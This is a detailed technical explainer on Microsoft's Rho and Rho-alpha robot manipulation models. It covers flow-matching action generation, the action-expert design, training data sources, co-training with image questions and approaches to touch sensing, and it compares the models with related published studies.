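Andrey Kolobov told TechTalks that the action expert is a small fraction of Rho-alpha, so most of the model must be the VLM, as in Rho. He also said that touch readings go straight to the action expert, so the VLM never has to process them. Microsoft could therefore have used a Phi model not specially prepared for touch.

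Microsoft published Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B in March 2026, after announcing Rho-alpha. Rho-alpha could still contain a version of that model, since Microsoft had it before the public did, or it could contain an older one. When Aneja and colleagues tested how well models locate items on a screen, the earlier Phi-4-mm-instruct scored 28.5% and the new model 88.2%. If Rho-alpha uses the newer model, it probably has a considerable advantage in finding the right button.

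## Generating two-armed movements

Rho's action expert, which turns Phi-Phy's output into movements, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps until they form an action chunk for both arms. Rho-alpha's action expert may work differently.

### Why Rho doesn't write its movements as text

RT-2 and OpenVLA wrote movements as text, which works for one arm that takes a few commands a second. But a one-second chunk for a YAM Box contains 30 movements of 20 numbers each, or 600 numbers. If each number is one token, the language model has to run 600 times. At 100 tokens a second, the robot would wait six seconds for each second of movement.

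A method called FAST compresses a chunk into far fewer tokens. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that π0-FAST, a version of π0 that uses FAST, performs as well as π0 with less training computation. Training on tokens may also preserve more of a VLM's existing knowledge, according to *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026). But π0-FAST generates its tokens so slowly that it needed twice as long to clear a table in a test in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

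Rounding adds relatively little error. If a movement can range over 20 centimetres, each of RT-2's 256 bins would be about 0.8 millimetres wide, which is much finer than the accuracy of the ALOHA arms.

A network could also output all 600 numbers in a single pass. Engineers usually train such a network by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its output and the demonstration. *MARS Policy* (2026) raises the usual objection that regression often struggles when one situation allows several valid movements. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and its goal, and half of the demonstrations go around it on the left and half on the right. The network gets the smallest average error by predicting the middle path, which would knock the mug over.

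### Flow matching with numbers

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a valid movement. For each training example, the software takes a number *a* from a demonstration and draws a random number *ε* from a bell curve centred on zero. It then picks a time *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = tε + (1 − t)a

The mixture is pure noise at t = 1 and the demonstrated movement at t = 0. The network receives the mixture, the time and information about the scene, and must predict the velocity, ε − a, which is the rate at which the mixture changes as t increases. The same demonstration can be reused many times with fresh noise. Bagaria and colleagues used eight draws for each training example in their simulated experiments.

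To generate a movement, Rho works backward from t = 1 to t = 0 in ten equal steps. At each step it subtracts a tenth of the predicted velocity.

Suppose the desired movement is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Both numbers are rescaled so that −1 and 1 mark the ends of the usual range in the data. If the gripper usually shifts by up to 10 centimetres either way, 0.8 means 8 centimetres to the right. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.5. The velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Each step subtracts a tenth of the velocity, which adds 0.12, so the starting value of −0.4 becomes −0.28 after one step, 0.2 after five and 0.8 after ten.

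A single step of 1.2 would have worked just as well here, but only because the calculation used the right answer. A trained network doesn't have that answer, so it has to estimate the velocity from the scene, the command, the position of the arms and the noisy numbers.

The mug example shows why several steps can help. Let −0.8 mean passing on the left and 0.8 passing on the right, with both equally common. If the starting noise is −0.4, even an ideal network has no basis at first for choosing a side, so its velocity points towards the average, 0. A single full step would end at 0, producing a movement that hits the mug. With ten steps, the number first moves to about −0.25. Because it is still negative, the left side becomes increasingly likely as the noise shrinks, and the last few steps bring the number to −0.8. Starting noise of 0.4 would lead to 0.8 instead. The starting noise can therefore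 affect which movement is generated, and Rho can also learn from people's corrections which starting noise to use.

Rho refines the whole chunk together. In its pretraining configuration, a chunk has 50 positions with 32 numbers each, though many of the numbers are padding. In their equations for π0, Black and colleagues number time in the opposite direction from Rho's, with noise at 0 and the finished movement at 1.

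### Does starting from noise really help?

The mug problem is real mathematically, but it may not be the main reason flow matching works well on robots. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow matching with regression on 28 benchmark tasks, using the same network designs for both. The two methods did about equally well on most tasks. Flow matching led by more than 5% on only a handful, which required high precision, such as hanging a tool on a stand.

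Pan and colleagues also looked at moments when either of two movements would be reasonable. The movements that the trained networks generated from different noise formed one cluster instead of two. Replacing the noise with zeros barely changed success on the tool-hanging task, which was 78% with zeros and 80% with noise. The benefit of flow matching seems to come from refining a movement in several steps, as long as training includes some noise. A simpler method with only two steps did about as well as full flow matching.

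This is still a good argument for flow matching in Rho, which is meant for jobs such as inserting plugs and closing latches. It's a weaker argument against tokens, because a model can refine tokens in several steps too. A month after Microsoft published Rho, *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated kitchen tasks. It used the same VLM and data for every method, and its token models predicted all the tokens in a chunk in parallel, which avoids the long wait. The table gives the best success rate for each method.

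| Output | One pass | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous numbers | 38.8% | 52.7% |
| Tokens | 49.2% | 53.9% |

The single-pass token model scored only 27.1% until Yi and colleagues added a technique that makes its choices more decisive. It had picked each token separately, so a movement could start around the left of an obstacle and then continue as if passing it on the right. Refining the tokens in several steps reduced this problem. The 1.2-point gap between the two multi-step methods is too small to show that either is better.

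Rho's developers had good reason to avoid generating tokens one by one. But these results are no evidence that continuous numbers are essential, and a version of Rho that refined tokens in parallel might work just as well.

### Inside the action expert

The action expert's 542 million parameters are arranged in 12 blocks. During pretraining it works on 51 tokens: one for the current state of the arms and one for each of the 50 positions in the chunk. Each position's token combines the numbers for both arms, so the expert always processes the left and right arms together. Every block does three things:

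1. The tokens exchange information with each other, so that each movement can fit with the ones before and after it.
2. They draw information from Phi-Phy's output, which tells them, for example, where the green button is.
3. A small network processes each token separately.

Each block also receives the current value of t, because the right adjustment depends on how much noise is left.

Each token from Phi-Phy's layer 14 is 3,072 numbers long. A learned conversion shortens it to 2,048 to fit the action expert, and all 12 blocks use the same converted output.

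The images and the command stay the same during the ten steps, so Rho runs Phi-Phy once and reuses the result. This saves a lot of computation, because Phi-Phy processes nearly 800 tokens and the action expert processes only 51. By a rough count, the ten passes through the action expert take less than a third as much computation as the single pass through Phi-Phy's image encoder and first 14 layers.

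The drawback is that Phi-Phy gets no information about the movement while it is being generated. If it did, it could in principle extract different details from the images as the plan became clearer. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes a model in which the VLM takes part in the refinement.

Training the two networks together can also disrupt what the VLM has already learned, because the action expert starts with random weights and its early errors change the VLM. In the table-clearing test in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0 had trouble following language instructions. Instruction following improved when the researchers stopped the action expert's errors from changing the VLM.

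Bagaria and colleagues instead let movement training change Phi-Phy, but with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the action expert's, and mixed in questions about images. They note that the evidence for full separation came from a model that probably had over 10,000 hours of robot data, much more than Rho. This argument is reasonable, but they have not systematically tested how well Rho follows varied instructions, where damage to Phi-Phy would be most likely to show.

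### Twenty numbers for two arms

Two arms use 20 of the 32 numbers at each position in a chunk. The other 12 are padding, which training ignores. They leave room for robots that need more numbers, such as those whose controls specify every joint.

Six of each arm's ten numbers describe the gripper's orientation, and the other four describe its shift and opening. Rho's six orientation numbers represent two directions, with three numbers each. One could be the way the fingers point and the other the way the side of the gripper faces. Together they determine the orientation, and they change smoothly as the gripper turns. Three angles would also be enough, but an angle can jump from 180 to −180 degrees when the gripper has hardly moved, and a network would have to learn that these very different numbers mean almost the same thing.

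The gripper opening is absolute, so the same number always means the same width. Shift and orientation are relative to the gripper's pose at the start of the chunk. If a gripper should move forward by 5 millimetres at each command, Rho's targets would be 5, 10, 15 millimetres and so on. If each target were measured from the previous one instead, every target would be 5 millimetres.

The difference matters when predictions are slightly wrong. If every step-by-step movement is half a millimetre short, the gripper ends up 12.5 millimetres short after 25 movements. The same error in each of Rho's targets leaves the gripper only half a millimetre short. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that measuring from the start of the chunk improved scores by about 10% on average across three tasks on a physical one-armed robot.

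Rho could also have used absolute positions on the table, which don't accumulate errors either, but reaching for the same mug in two places would then take different numbers even if the hand moved the same way. Bagaria and colleagues avoided absolute positions because models tend to memorize them. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a flow-matching model made 91.4% average progress on its tasks with relative gripper movements and 74.0% with absolute positions.

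In simulated tests by Yi and colleagues, a continuous flow-matching model succeeded in 52.7% of trials with movements relative to the start of the chunk, 50.2% with step-by-step movements and 39.0% with absolute positions. Movements relative to the start of the chunk have a large advantage over absolute positions in both studies, but their advantage over step-by-step movements could be small.

As a side effect of Rho's format, the numbers grow along the chunk. The first shift might be a few millimetres and the last 15 centimetres. If they shared one scale, the early values would all be close to zero and the network could fail to learn the differences between them. Bagaria and colleagues therefore rescale each position in the chunk separately.

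Rho's developers also had to choose between gripper poses and joint angles. Feng and colleagues found that joint angles worked better when training on one robot with plenty of data, while gripper poses worked better for transferring skills between robots. Rho's pretraining covers more than a dozen embodiments, so gripper poses suit it well.

Chunks have advantages beyond making fewer predictions. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that made a new prediction for every movement but used an image from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks, it did at least as well as executing whole chunks. People's movements were also easiest to predict from an image ten steps old, perhaps because people take time to react. Lazzati and colleagues also found that training a network to predict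 chunks makes it more robust, much as combining several networks would, because it learns to predict each movement from many different earlier images.

### Finding the right shape

Bagaria and colleagues tested different action experts on RoboEval, a set of eight simulated two-armed tasks. They pretrained each version on 15% of the training mixture, adapted it to the tasks and ran each task 300 times.

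Width is how many numbers the expert uses to represent each token. Attention heads are separate channels through which tokens exchange information, and each head can capture a different relationship between tokens.

| Width | Heads | Numbers per head | Blocks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 61.7% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 16 | 64.0% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 32 | 64.2% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 16 | 62.3% |
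| 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 67.3% |

The best version combined the larger width with 128 numbers per head. Doubling the number of blocks in a narrower expert made almost no difference. Most of the gain came from difficult tasks that involve contact or precision, such as lifting a flat book from a table and stacking blocks.

That version had 1.649 billion parameters, which is a lot for a part that runs ten times per chunk. Nearly half were in the networks that adjust each block to the current value of t. Sharing one such network among all the blocks, with a small correction for each, reduced the total to 882 million without changing the success rate. Letting groups of heads share some calculations reduced it to 693 million, and removing four blocks reduced it to 542 million. The final version succeeded in 67.1% of trials.

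The loss of 0.2 points is well within the variation between test runs. The wide version scored almost the same with two thirds fewer parameters, which suggests that it did not score best just because it was bigger. Its three-point lead over the next-best shape is less certain than it looks, because the repeated runs retested the same trained models and do not show how much the scores would change if Microsoft trained each version again.

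### One layer or many?

Bagaria and colleagues also tried connecting each block of the action expert to a different layer of Phi-Phy. This lowered success from 67.3% to 60.5%, a larger difference than any between the shapes in the table. Access to several layers could plausibly have helped, since early layers might preserve fine visual detail while later ones relate it to the command.

This result appears to conflict with the design of π0.5. According to *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026), π0.5's action expert has as many layers as its VLM and draws on the VLM layer by layer. Like Rho, π0.5 still runs the VLM only once per chunk. Its action expert has 311.5 million parameters (*MambaAct*, 2026), fewer than Rho's.

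Nvidia's GR00T N1 is closer to Rho. Its action expert uses the output of one intermediate layer, and Nvidia discards the layers above it.

Rho's experiment does not show that π0.5's design is worse, because Bagaria and colleagues tested a different mechanism. In π0.5, the movement tokens join the VLM's own attention calculations at each layer. π0.5 also had much more robot data, which may be necessary to make good use of so many connections. Bagaria and colleagues cite a study of MolmoAct2, whose data scale is closer to Rho's, in which single-layer and layer-by-layer designs performed about equally well. At that scale, a single layer is probably the better choice because it is simpler and uses less memory.

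## Assembling the training data

Rho's action expert starts pretraining with random weights, so everything it learns about moving arms comes from the training data, which Microsoft calls Rho-Tomyum. About 90% of pretraining steps use recordings of movements, and 10% use questions about images. The recordings come from people steering robots, people using hand-held grippers, public datasets and simulation.

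### Where the recordings come from

The recordings closest to Rho's later work are proprietary teleoperated demonstrations on the YAM Box, UR AI Trainer and FR3 Duo. They show long, delicate tasks through the cameras of the robots that Rho is meant to control. Scale AI, a company that produces training data, recorded the UR AI Trainer demonstrations. The YAM Box recordings come from laboratories and everyday settings, and Microsoft later used a 289-hour sample of them to train the YAM version of Rho.

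Recording demonstrations by teleoperation requires a robot on site. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hand-held gripper with a camera, called UMI, that removes this requirement. A person does the task with one gripper, or one in each hand, and software reconstructs the gripper's path from the recording. UMI is cheap and portable, and people without robotics training can use it. Robots have learned to wash a dish and fold a sweater from UMI recordings.

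Rho's training data includes proprietary recordings of this kind, made with standard YAM grippers, so the fingers match the robot's. But these recordings don't include a robot arm, and a person can easily move a gripper in ways that an arm bolted to a table cannot.

Other groups have used far more data from hand-held grippers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, collected more than 10,000 hours, and Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Xiaomi on more than 100,000. Rho's whole mixture is much smaller than either. More hours may not help a robot model as reliably as more text helps a language model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, consider this an open question because robot datasets differ so much in their robots, sensors and movements.

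The public recordings include a small part of Open X-Embodiment, a collection from many robotics laboratories. Bagaria and colleagues started from a selection called Magic Soup and left out seven of its datasets. They call the remainder Amuse Bouche, and it is the only one-armed data in the mixture. It adds other robots and scenes, but the model can't learn from it how to coordinate two arms.

The image questions come from two public datasets, RoboPoint and RefSpatial. Phi-Phy had already trained on parts of both, so the questions are partly a refresher, meant to protect its existing skills while it trains on movements.

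### Letting a simulated robot teach itself

The simulated recordings show a UR AI Trainer in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, controlled by a program instead of a person. The program learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries movements, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts to get more of it. Bagaria and colleagues used a method similar to OmniReset, which three members of the Rho team helped develop. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniReset.

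Reinforcement learning often fails at handling objects because the program never gets far enough to succeed. A simulated arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a peg, turn it and push it into a hole. OmniReset gets around this by starting many of the attempts partway through the task. The user specifies the object to move, where it should end up and the area in which the robot can work. The software then does the rest:

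1. It calculates 1,000 ways to grip the object.
2. It places the object at its goal and knocks it loose with small random forces. This produces positions such as a peg halfway out of its hole.
3. It creates four sets of starting states. The gripper may be somewhere above the table, right next to the object, holding the object in the air, or touching the object when it is almost at the goal.
4. It discards states that are physically impossible.
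5. It runs many simulated robots at once, drawing their starting states from all four sets.

Every task uses the same reward function. The reward rises when the program finishes the task, brings the object closer to its goal or keeps the gripper near the object, and falls when the program moves jerkily or unsafely.

The program tends to learn a task backwards, starting with pushing in a peg that is almost in place. Once it can do that, getting the peg to the hole becomes worthwhile, and eventually it can do the whole task from the beginning. Yin and colleagues did not program this order or the techniques that came out of it. When screwing in a table leg, the robot pushes the leg against the table to get a better grip. When inserting a drawer, it flips the drawer over and pushes it in without grasping it.

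In simulation, the researchers compared OmniReset with three methods that each received 100 successful demonstrations. When the object could start anywhere in an area of 40 by 30 centimetres, those methods performed poorly, while OmniReset consistently had high success rates.

The resulting program needs the exact position of every object, which a physical robot doesn't have. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 of its runs with realistic images and trained a second network to imitate them using only cameras and the robot's own readings. They varied the lighting, textures and camera positions so the network would not depend on how the simulator looked. They then tested the network on a one-armed physical robot without training it on any physical demonstrations.

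| Success rate | Insert a peg | Screw in a table leg | Insert a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with exact positions, in simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Camera network, in simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera network, on a physical robot | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera network, first try on a physical robot | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |
| Network trained on 100 physical demonstrations | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

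The percentages in the last row fit one success per task, in 41, 55 and 52 attempts. The gap is huge, but it is between 80,000 simulated runs and 100 physical demonstrations. The result shows that a computer can produce enough simulated runs to make up for their not being real, but not that one simulated run is as useful as one real demonstration.

Success in simulation was also a poor predictor of success on the physical robot. The drawer looked like the easiest task for the camera network in simulation, but it was by far the hardest on the real robot. Most successes with the peg came after the robot had dropped it and tried again. These recoveries could be useful in training data, because people recording demonstrations usually try not to drop things.

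The simulated runs serve as additional demonstrations for Rho. Bagaria and colleagues kept only the successful runs and randomized object colours, camera positions and focal lengths. The tasks are stacking cubes and placing or inserting objects with the left or right arm. The placement tasks use ten everyday objects in more than 80 combinations of object and destination.

Most of these tasks seem to need only one arm at a time. That fits the limits of OmniReset, which moves one rigid object to a goal. Yin and colleagues left open whether it would work for grasps that need two arms, and it does not cover cloth or cables.

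### A smaller role than in January

When Microsoft announced Rho-alpha, it said simulation played "a key role" in making up for the lack of robot data. The company described a pipeline that combined simulated runs with physical robot demonstrations from commercial and public datasets. Deepu Talla of Nvidia said simulated data was speeding up the development of models like Rho-alpha.

Simulation plays a much smaller part in Rho. The simulated runs cover only one of the three target robots. When Microsoft later trained a version of Rho for that robot, it used about 260 hours of physical demonstrations and about 36 hours of simulated runs, so simulation made up roughly an eighth of the total. The simulated runs covered 5 tasks, while the physical demonstrations covered 28 families of tasks.

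Microsoft may not have overstated the role of simulation in January. The announcement presented it as especially useful for touch, which is scarce in recorded data and which Rho doesn't use. Rho-alpha may have learned from a larger share of simulated data, but Microsoft has not published the figures. Bagaria and colleagues did not train a version of Rho without the simulated runs, so nobody knows how much even that small amount helped.

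### Making the recordings compatible

These sources record movement differently. One dataset might store joint angles 50 times a second and another gripper positions 18 times a second. A hand-held gripper has no arm joints to record. All of the sources can provide a gripper's path, which is another reason for Rho's gripper-based movement format.

Other developers have solved the problem differently. Bagaria and colleagues contrast their format with that of RDT-1B, which has 128 slots with fixed physical meanings and leaves a slot empty if a robot doesn't need it. GR00T N1 uses a separate small network for each robot to translate its movements into a shared internal format. Rho's developers deal with the differences between robots when preparing the data, so a single network can handle every robot in the mixture.

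The datasets also need a common scale. For each dataset, each number in a movement and each position in the chunk, the software finds the range that contains the middle 98% of values. It then maps the ends of that range to −1 and 1. Suppose the range for sideways shifts in one dataset, ten movements into a chunk, is −4 to 4 centimetres. A shift of 2 centimetres becomes 0.5. A rare shift of 8 centimetres would become 2, but the software limits it to 1.5 so that one jerk or sensor error can't have a large effect on training.

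Without this step, most of the network's error would come from the datasets with the largest movements, and fine work would have little effect on training. But the same number now means different distances on different robots. If another dataset has a range of 10 centimetres either way, 0.5 means 5 centimetres. The network has to infer the kind of robot it is controlling from the images and the position of the arms, and the software converts its output back using that robot's ranges.

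The time between movements also differs between robots. A one-second chunk has 30 movements for a YAM Box and 18 for a UR AI Trainer, so the eighteenth movement is 0.6 seconds ahead on the YAM Box and one second ahead on the UR AI Trainer.

Finally, Bagaria and colleagues gave each source a fixed weight that determines how often training uses it. If they had pooled all the recordings without weights, the largest datasets would have dominated, regardless of their relevance to two-armed work.

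### Deleting mistakes or labelling them

People make mistakes in long, fiddly demonstrations, such as missing a socket or letting a tool slip. Bagaria and colleagues cut the segments labeled as containing mistakes from the raw recordings of the three target robots. The public datasets may still contain clumsy demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence made different choices for its models. According to Bagaria and colleagues, it used recordings with mistakes to pretrain π0.5 but left them out of the later stage, while for π0.7 it kept them and labeled them as mistakes.

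If one in twenty demonstrations misses the socket on the first attempt, a network trained on all of them can learn to miss it too. Deleting the misses prevents that, but as π0's developers had pointed out, a model trained on few mistakes doesn't learn to recover from them.

Labels could in principle let the network learn from the images and physical events in bad segments without repeating the mistakes. During training, the network learns which movements go with the label "mistake" and which don't. When the robot is working, the software prompts the network for movements without that label. This works only if the labels are accurate and the network's output depends on them.

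The difference may be smaller than it sounds. If a person drops a plug and picks it up again, cutting out only the drop leaves a recording that starts with the plug lying in an awkward place, and the network can still learn to recover from there. How many of these recoveries stay in the data depends on where the recordings are cut.

Microsoft already had the labels, so it could have tried the π0.7 approach without relabelling the data. Bagaria and colleagues did not compare that approach with deletion, and neither is clearly better on the evidence so far. Deletion is a reasonable choice for Rho because it learns from people's corrections in a later stage of training.

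### Nine batches of movements to one of questions

Pretraining ran on 48 Nvidia B200 processors. At each step, the software randomly chooses a batch of robot data (90% probability) or image questions (10%). For a robot batch, it adjusts Phi-Phy and the action expert to reduce the error in the predicted velocities. For a question batch, it leaves out the action expert and trains Phi-Phy to produce the right answer in words or coordinates.

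Robot batches are also larger, with 3,072 examples compared with 384 in a question batch, because questions take up more room. Over ten typical steps, Rho trains on 27,648 robot examples and 384 questions, a ratio of 72 to one. Xiaomi trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a smaller model than Rho, on one part image-and-language data to six parts robot data. If that ratio counts examples, image-and-language examples were 12 times as common relative to robot examples as questions are in Rho's training.

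Bagaria and colleagues also multiply the error on questions by 0.02 before using it to adjust the network. The error on a question measures how low a probability the network gave the right words, while the error on a movement is a squared difference between velocities. Because the two have different scales, the multiplier doesn't mean that a question counts for 2% as much as a movement. The nine-to-one ratio determines how often questions appear in training, and the multiplier keeps them from changing Phi-Phy too much.

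The software randomly changes the colours in all camera views to make the images more varied. It also slightly rotates and crops the view from the fixed camera, but does not change the geometry of the wrist views.

### Do the image questions help?

Bagaria and colleagues tested the mixture by training three versions of Rho. They pretrained one on robot data and questions about images, and another on robot data alone, using 15% of the robot data in both cases. The third started from Phi-Phy without this pretraining. They then adapted all three to LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one arm, and to RoboEval, the simulated two-armed tasks they also used to choose the shape of the action expert.

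| Pretraining | LIBERO, 20,000 steps | RoboEval, 20,000 steps | RoboEval, 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 54.2% | 61.0% |
| Robot data | 94.3% | 55.8% | 65.2% |
| Robot data and image questions | 96.3% | 62.3% | 67.3% |

Although image questions contain no movements, they improved the results in every column. Their largest gains on LIBERO were in tasks with several stages (from 92.7% to 96.0%) and tasks where the robot has to work out the goal from the instruction (from 94.7% to 97.7%).

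On RoboEval, the questions added 6.5 points after 20,000 steps but 2.1 after 40,000. They seem to help the model adapt faster more than they raise its final score. By contrast, the gain from pretraining on robot data alone, compared with no pretraining, grew from 1.6 points at 20,000 steps to 4.2 at 40,000.

The 2.1-point gain from the image questions is uncertain. In the same setup, halving the action expert's learning rate lowered success from 67.3% to 64.1%, and doubling it lowered success to 63.3%, so both changes had a larger effect than the questions did. The version with questions probably also had slightly more training in total, since the question batches were added to the robot data. The test treats all the robot data as one block, so it can't show whether the data from hand-held grippers or the public datasets were worth including.

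*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Co-training means training on the robot's own demonstrations together with other kinds of data. The researchers, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 robot models and tested them in 58,000 simulated runs and 2,835 physical ones. Their image questions came from RoboPoint and RefSpatial, which Rho also uses.

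Lin and colleagues found that the image questions helped with new tasks, changed surroundings and spoken-style instructions, but made no significant difference on tasks that the model had already trained on. This can be reconciled with Rho's results on LIBERO and RoboEval, because Rho trained on those tasks before the test but only after pretraining. When Lin and colleagues finetuned a co-trained model on three new tasks with 200 demonstrations each, it completed 90.2% of the work on average and did better than a model that had started from robot data alone. The co-trained model had trained on several kinds of extra data, so its advantage can't be credited to the image questions alone.

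The study also found that the vision-language part of the model lost all ability to produce language after training only on robot data. Adding image questions prevented this, and the vision-language part then did better on most tests of vision and language than it had before robot training. Phi-Phy may be less likely to lose this ability because it learns so slowly during robot training, but Bagaria and colleagues did not measure its language ability afterwards.

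Lin and colleagues' results also support the order of Rho's training. Data from other robots helped most in the first phase and added little once the model was specializing in its own robot, while image questions helped in both phases. Rho's training likewise moves from many robots to one and keeps the image questions until the final training on a target task.

Rho's training mixture lacks descriptions of what people's hands are doing in ordinary videos, one of the most useful types of data in the study. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 write these descriptions, which produced 9 million examples without a robot or a special gripper. Training on them helped the study's model handle new tasks and unfamiliar objects, so they would be an obvious addition to a future Rho.

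## Adding a sense of touch

Microsoft gave Rho-alpha touch sensors for moments when cameras don't show enough. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, for example, the gripper and the plug hide the holes from the cameras just when precision matters most. If the pins land a millimetre to one side, they press against the plastic instead of going in. The camera images look almost the same either way, but the forces on the fingers are very different.

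### What contact reveals

A plug that misses its holes pushes back against the gripper, and if only one pin catches, the plug also twists between the fingers. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Xiang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) points out that the robot doesn't have to measure these forces accurately, since even a very rough reading of their direction can show which way to shift the plug. A sharp rise in resistance later can mean the plug is all the way in.

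Touch sensing can also reveal when an object is slipping. A finger holds an object as long as the sideways force on it stays below the squeezing force times the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the two materials. Suppose two fingers each press on a plug with 10 newtons and the coefficient is 0.5. Each finger can resist 5 newtons of sideways force, for a total of 10. If pushing the plug into its socket takes 15 newtons, the fingers slide along the plug. A robot rarely knows the coefficient, so it detects slip from vibrations or from the way the sensor's soft surface stretches. Part of the contact usually starts to slide before the rest, which can give the robot time to tighten its grip.

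A camera can show that a sponge is touching a plate, but not how hard it is pressing. Rho outputs positions, not forces, so the same movements press harder if the plate is two millimetres thicker than usual.

A robot without touch sensors can still get some indication of force from how far its arms lag behind their commands, as ALOHA does. Rho can't use this lag directly, because its input doesn't include each gripper's last commanded position.

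### Fingertip sensors and wrist sensors

In a touch sensor, a soft part, such as a gel or a rubber pad, deforms when it touches an object, and the sensor converts the deformation into an electrical signal. Xiang and colleagues group these sensors by how many points each one measures.

| Sensor | What it records | Strength | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force/torque sensor, at the wrist or fingertip | One overall force, often with the twist | Usually the most precise | No shape of the contact |
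| Sensor array | Pressure at 4 to 100 points, several millimetres apart | A rough shape | Too coarse for texture or exact shape |
| Camera-based sensor | Images of a soft surface deforming, taken from inside the finger | Very fine detail | Bulky |

A sensor at the wrist measures the total load on everything beyond it. It registers a plug hitting the front of a socket, but not how hard the fingers are squeezing, because the two fingers push in opposite directions and their forces cancel out before they reach the wrist. A robot could crush an egg with hardly any change in the wrist reading. Sensors on the fingertips can pick up both the squeeze and the collision, but they also rub against every object the robot grips.

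### Where touch can enter the model

One option is to treat touch as another input to the vision-language model. *Tactile-VLA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to compress a series of touch readings into a single token, which the VLM processes together with the image patches and the words. The VLM can then learn to connect touch readings with what it has already learned from text, such as that eggs are fragile and that "gently" means with little force.

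But a VLM's original training contains no touch data, and adding a new kind of input can damage what it has already learned. Every new touch reading also has to pass through the VLM, which is the largest and slowest part of the model. *TAP-VLA* (2026) addresses the first problem by drawing the touch readings onto the camera images. This requires no change to the model's architecture, but the readings still have to go through the VLM.

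Touch can also have its own encoder that feeds the action expert directly. In *FTP-1*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a separate 300-million-parameter network for touch. Their action expert draws on both this network and the VLM, but the VLM receives no touch data because it could be disturbed by it. Xiang and colleagues cite experiments with another model, TA-VLA, which worked best when its action expert, rather than another part of the model, received data on the twisting forces on the robot. The drawback is that the VLM can't use touch to rethink the task, for example by deciding that a slippery object needs a different grip.

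Neither option solves the problem of long action chunks. Rho can go more than 0.8 seconds without a new reading, and a plug can slip out of a gripper in much less time.

A fast touch loop can correct the movements in between. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, like Rho, turns noise into movements in ten steps. Its action expert uses the camera images to do the first six steps once per chunk of 16 movements. A separate touch network does the last four steps, and repeats them with fresh touch readings after every four movements. These repeats are quick because the model doesn't process the images again. Rho generates movements by nearly the same method, so Microsoft could probably train a version of it that works this way.

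In *VLA-Touch*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2025) leave a finished VLA unchanged and train a separate, smaller controller to adjust its movements using touch. This helps anyone who can't afford to retrain a large model. Their controller runs only eight times a second, though, and they acknowledge that it doesn't make full use of sensors that can deliver 25 or more readings a second. Fast loops also have little time for computation, so Xiang and colleagues find that they usually use simple force readings rather than detailed images from inside the finger.

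### Touch in Rho-alpha and Rho

Andrey Kolobov told TechTalks in January that physical senses were meant to make Rho-alpha "more reactive and adaptive", which is why touch bypasses the VLM and goes straight to the action expert. His long-term goal, not yet met in January, was for all or part of the action expert to run much more often on touch and arm position than on images and language.

The article also makes claims that are the journalist's reading, not quotations from Kolobov. One is that the robot can react to resistance "instantly". If Rho-alpha works in chunks as Rho does, it can react only when it predicts the next chunk. Another is that touch can't be represented as discrete tokens. This is wrong in general, because Niu and colleagues convert recent forces into discrete codes, and their model did worse without these codes (58% against 65% on six tasks). The claim therefore doesn't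 justify bypassing the VLM, though Microsoft had good reasons to do so.

Rho takes only images, an instruction and the state of the arms and grippers as input. Bagaria and colleagues leave touch for future work. They attribute the field's slow progress with touch to the lack of standard sensors, the sensors' technical shortcomings and the small number of robots that have them. These problems have kept touch data scarce.

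According to the contribution notes, Tess Hellebrekers did experiment with several ways of adding touch to Rho, but the report leaves these experiments out. She also set up touch hardware on the UR AI Trainer. The experiments may have failed or been unfinished. Their omission is evidence that touch didn't give Rho a large and easy gain, since the team would have had good reason to publish one. The evidence is weak, though, because Microsoft wanted to release a model for common robots, most of which have no touch sensors.

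Microsoft's announcement, Kolobov's comments and the Rho report contain no measurement of how much touch helps Rho-alpha. The best available evidence comes from other models.

### How much touch has helped elsewhere

The table shows the most informative comparison for each of the four models described above. The last column matters as much as the scores because the model without touch often differed in other ways.

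| Model | Test | With touch | Without touch | The model without touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactile-VLA | Unplugging a charger and plugging it in elsewhere | 90% | 40% | π0, which also has no force control |
| VLA-Touch | Wiping a plate | 60% | 35% | The same system, with touch removed from the controller |
| T-Rex | Six tasks with robot hands | 65% | 42% | The same model without touch inputs |
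| FTP-1 | Six simulated tasks | 66.7% | 57.0% | π0.5, with extra training on the same robot data |

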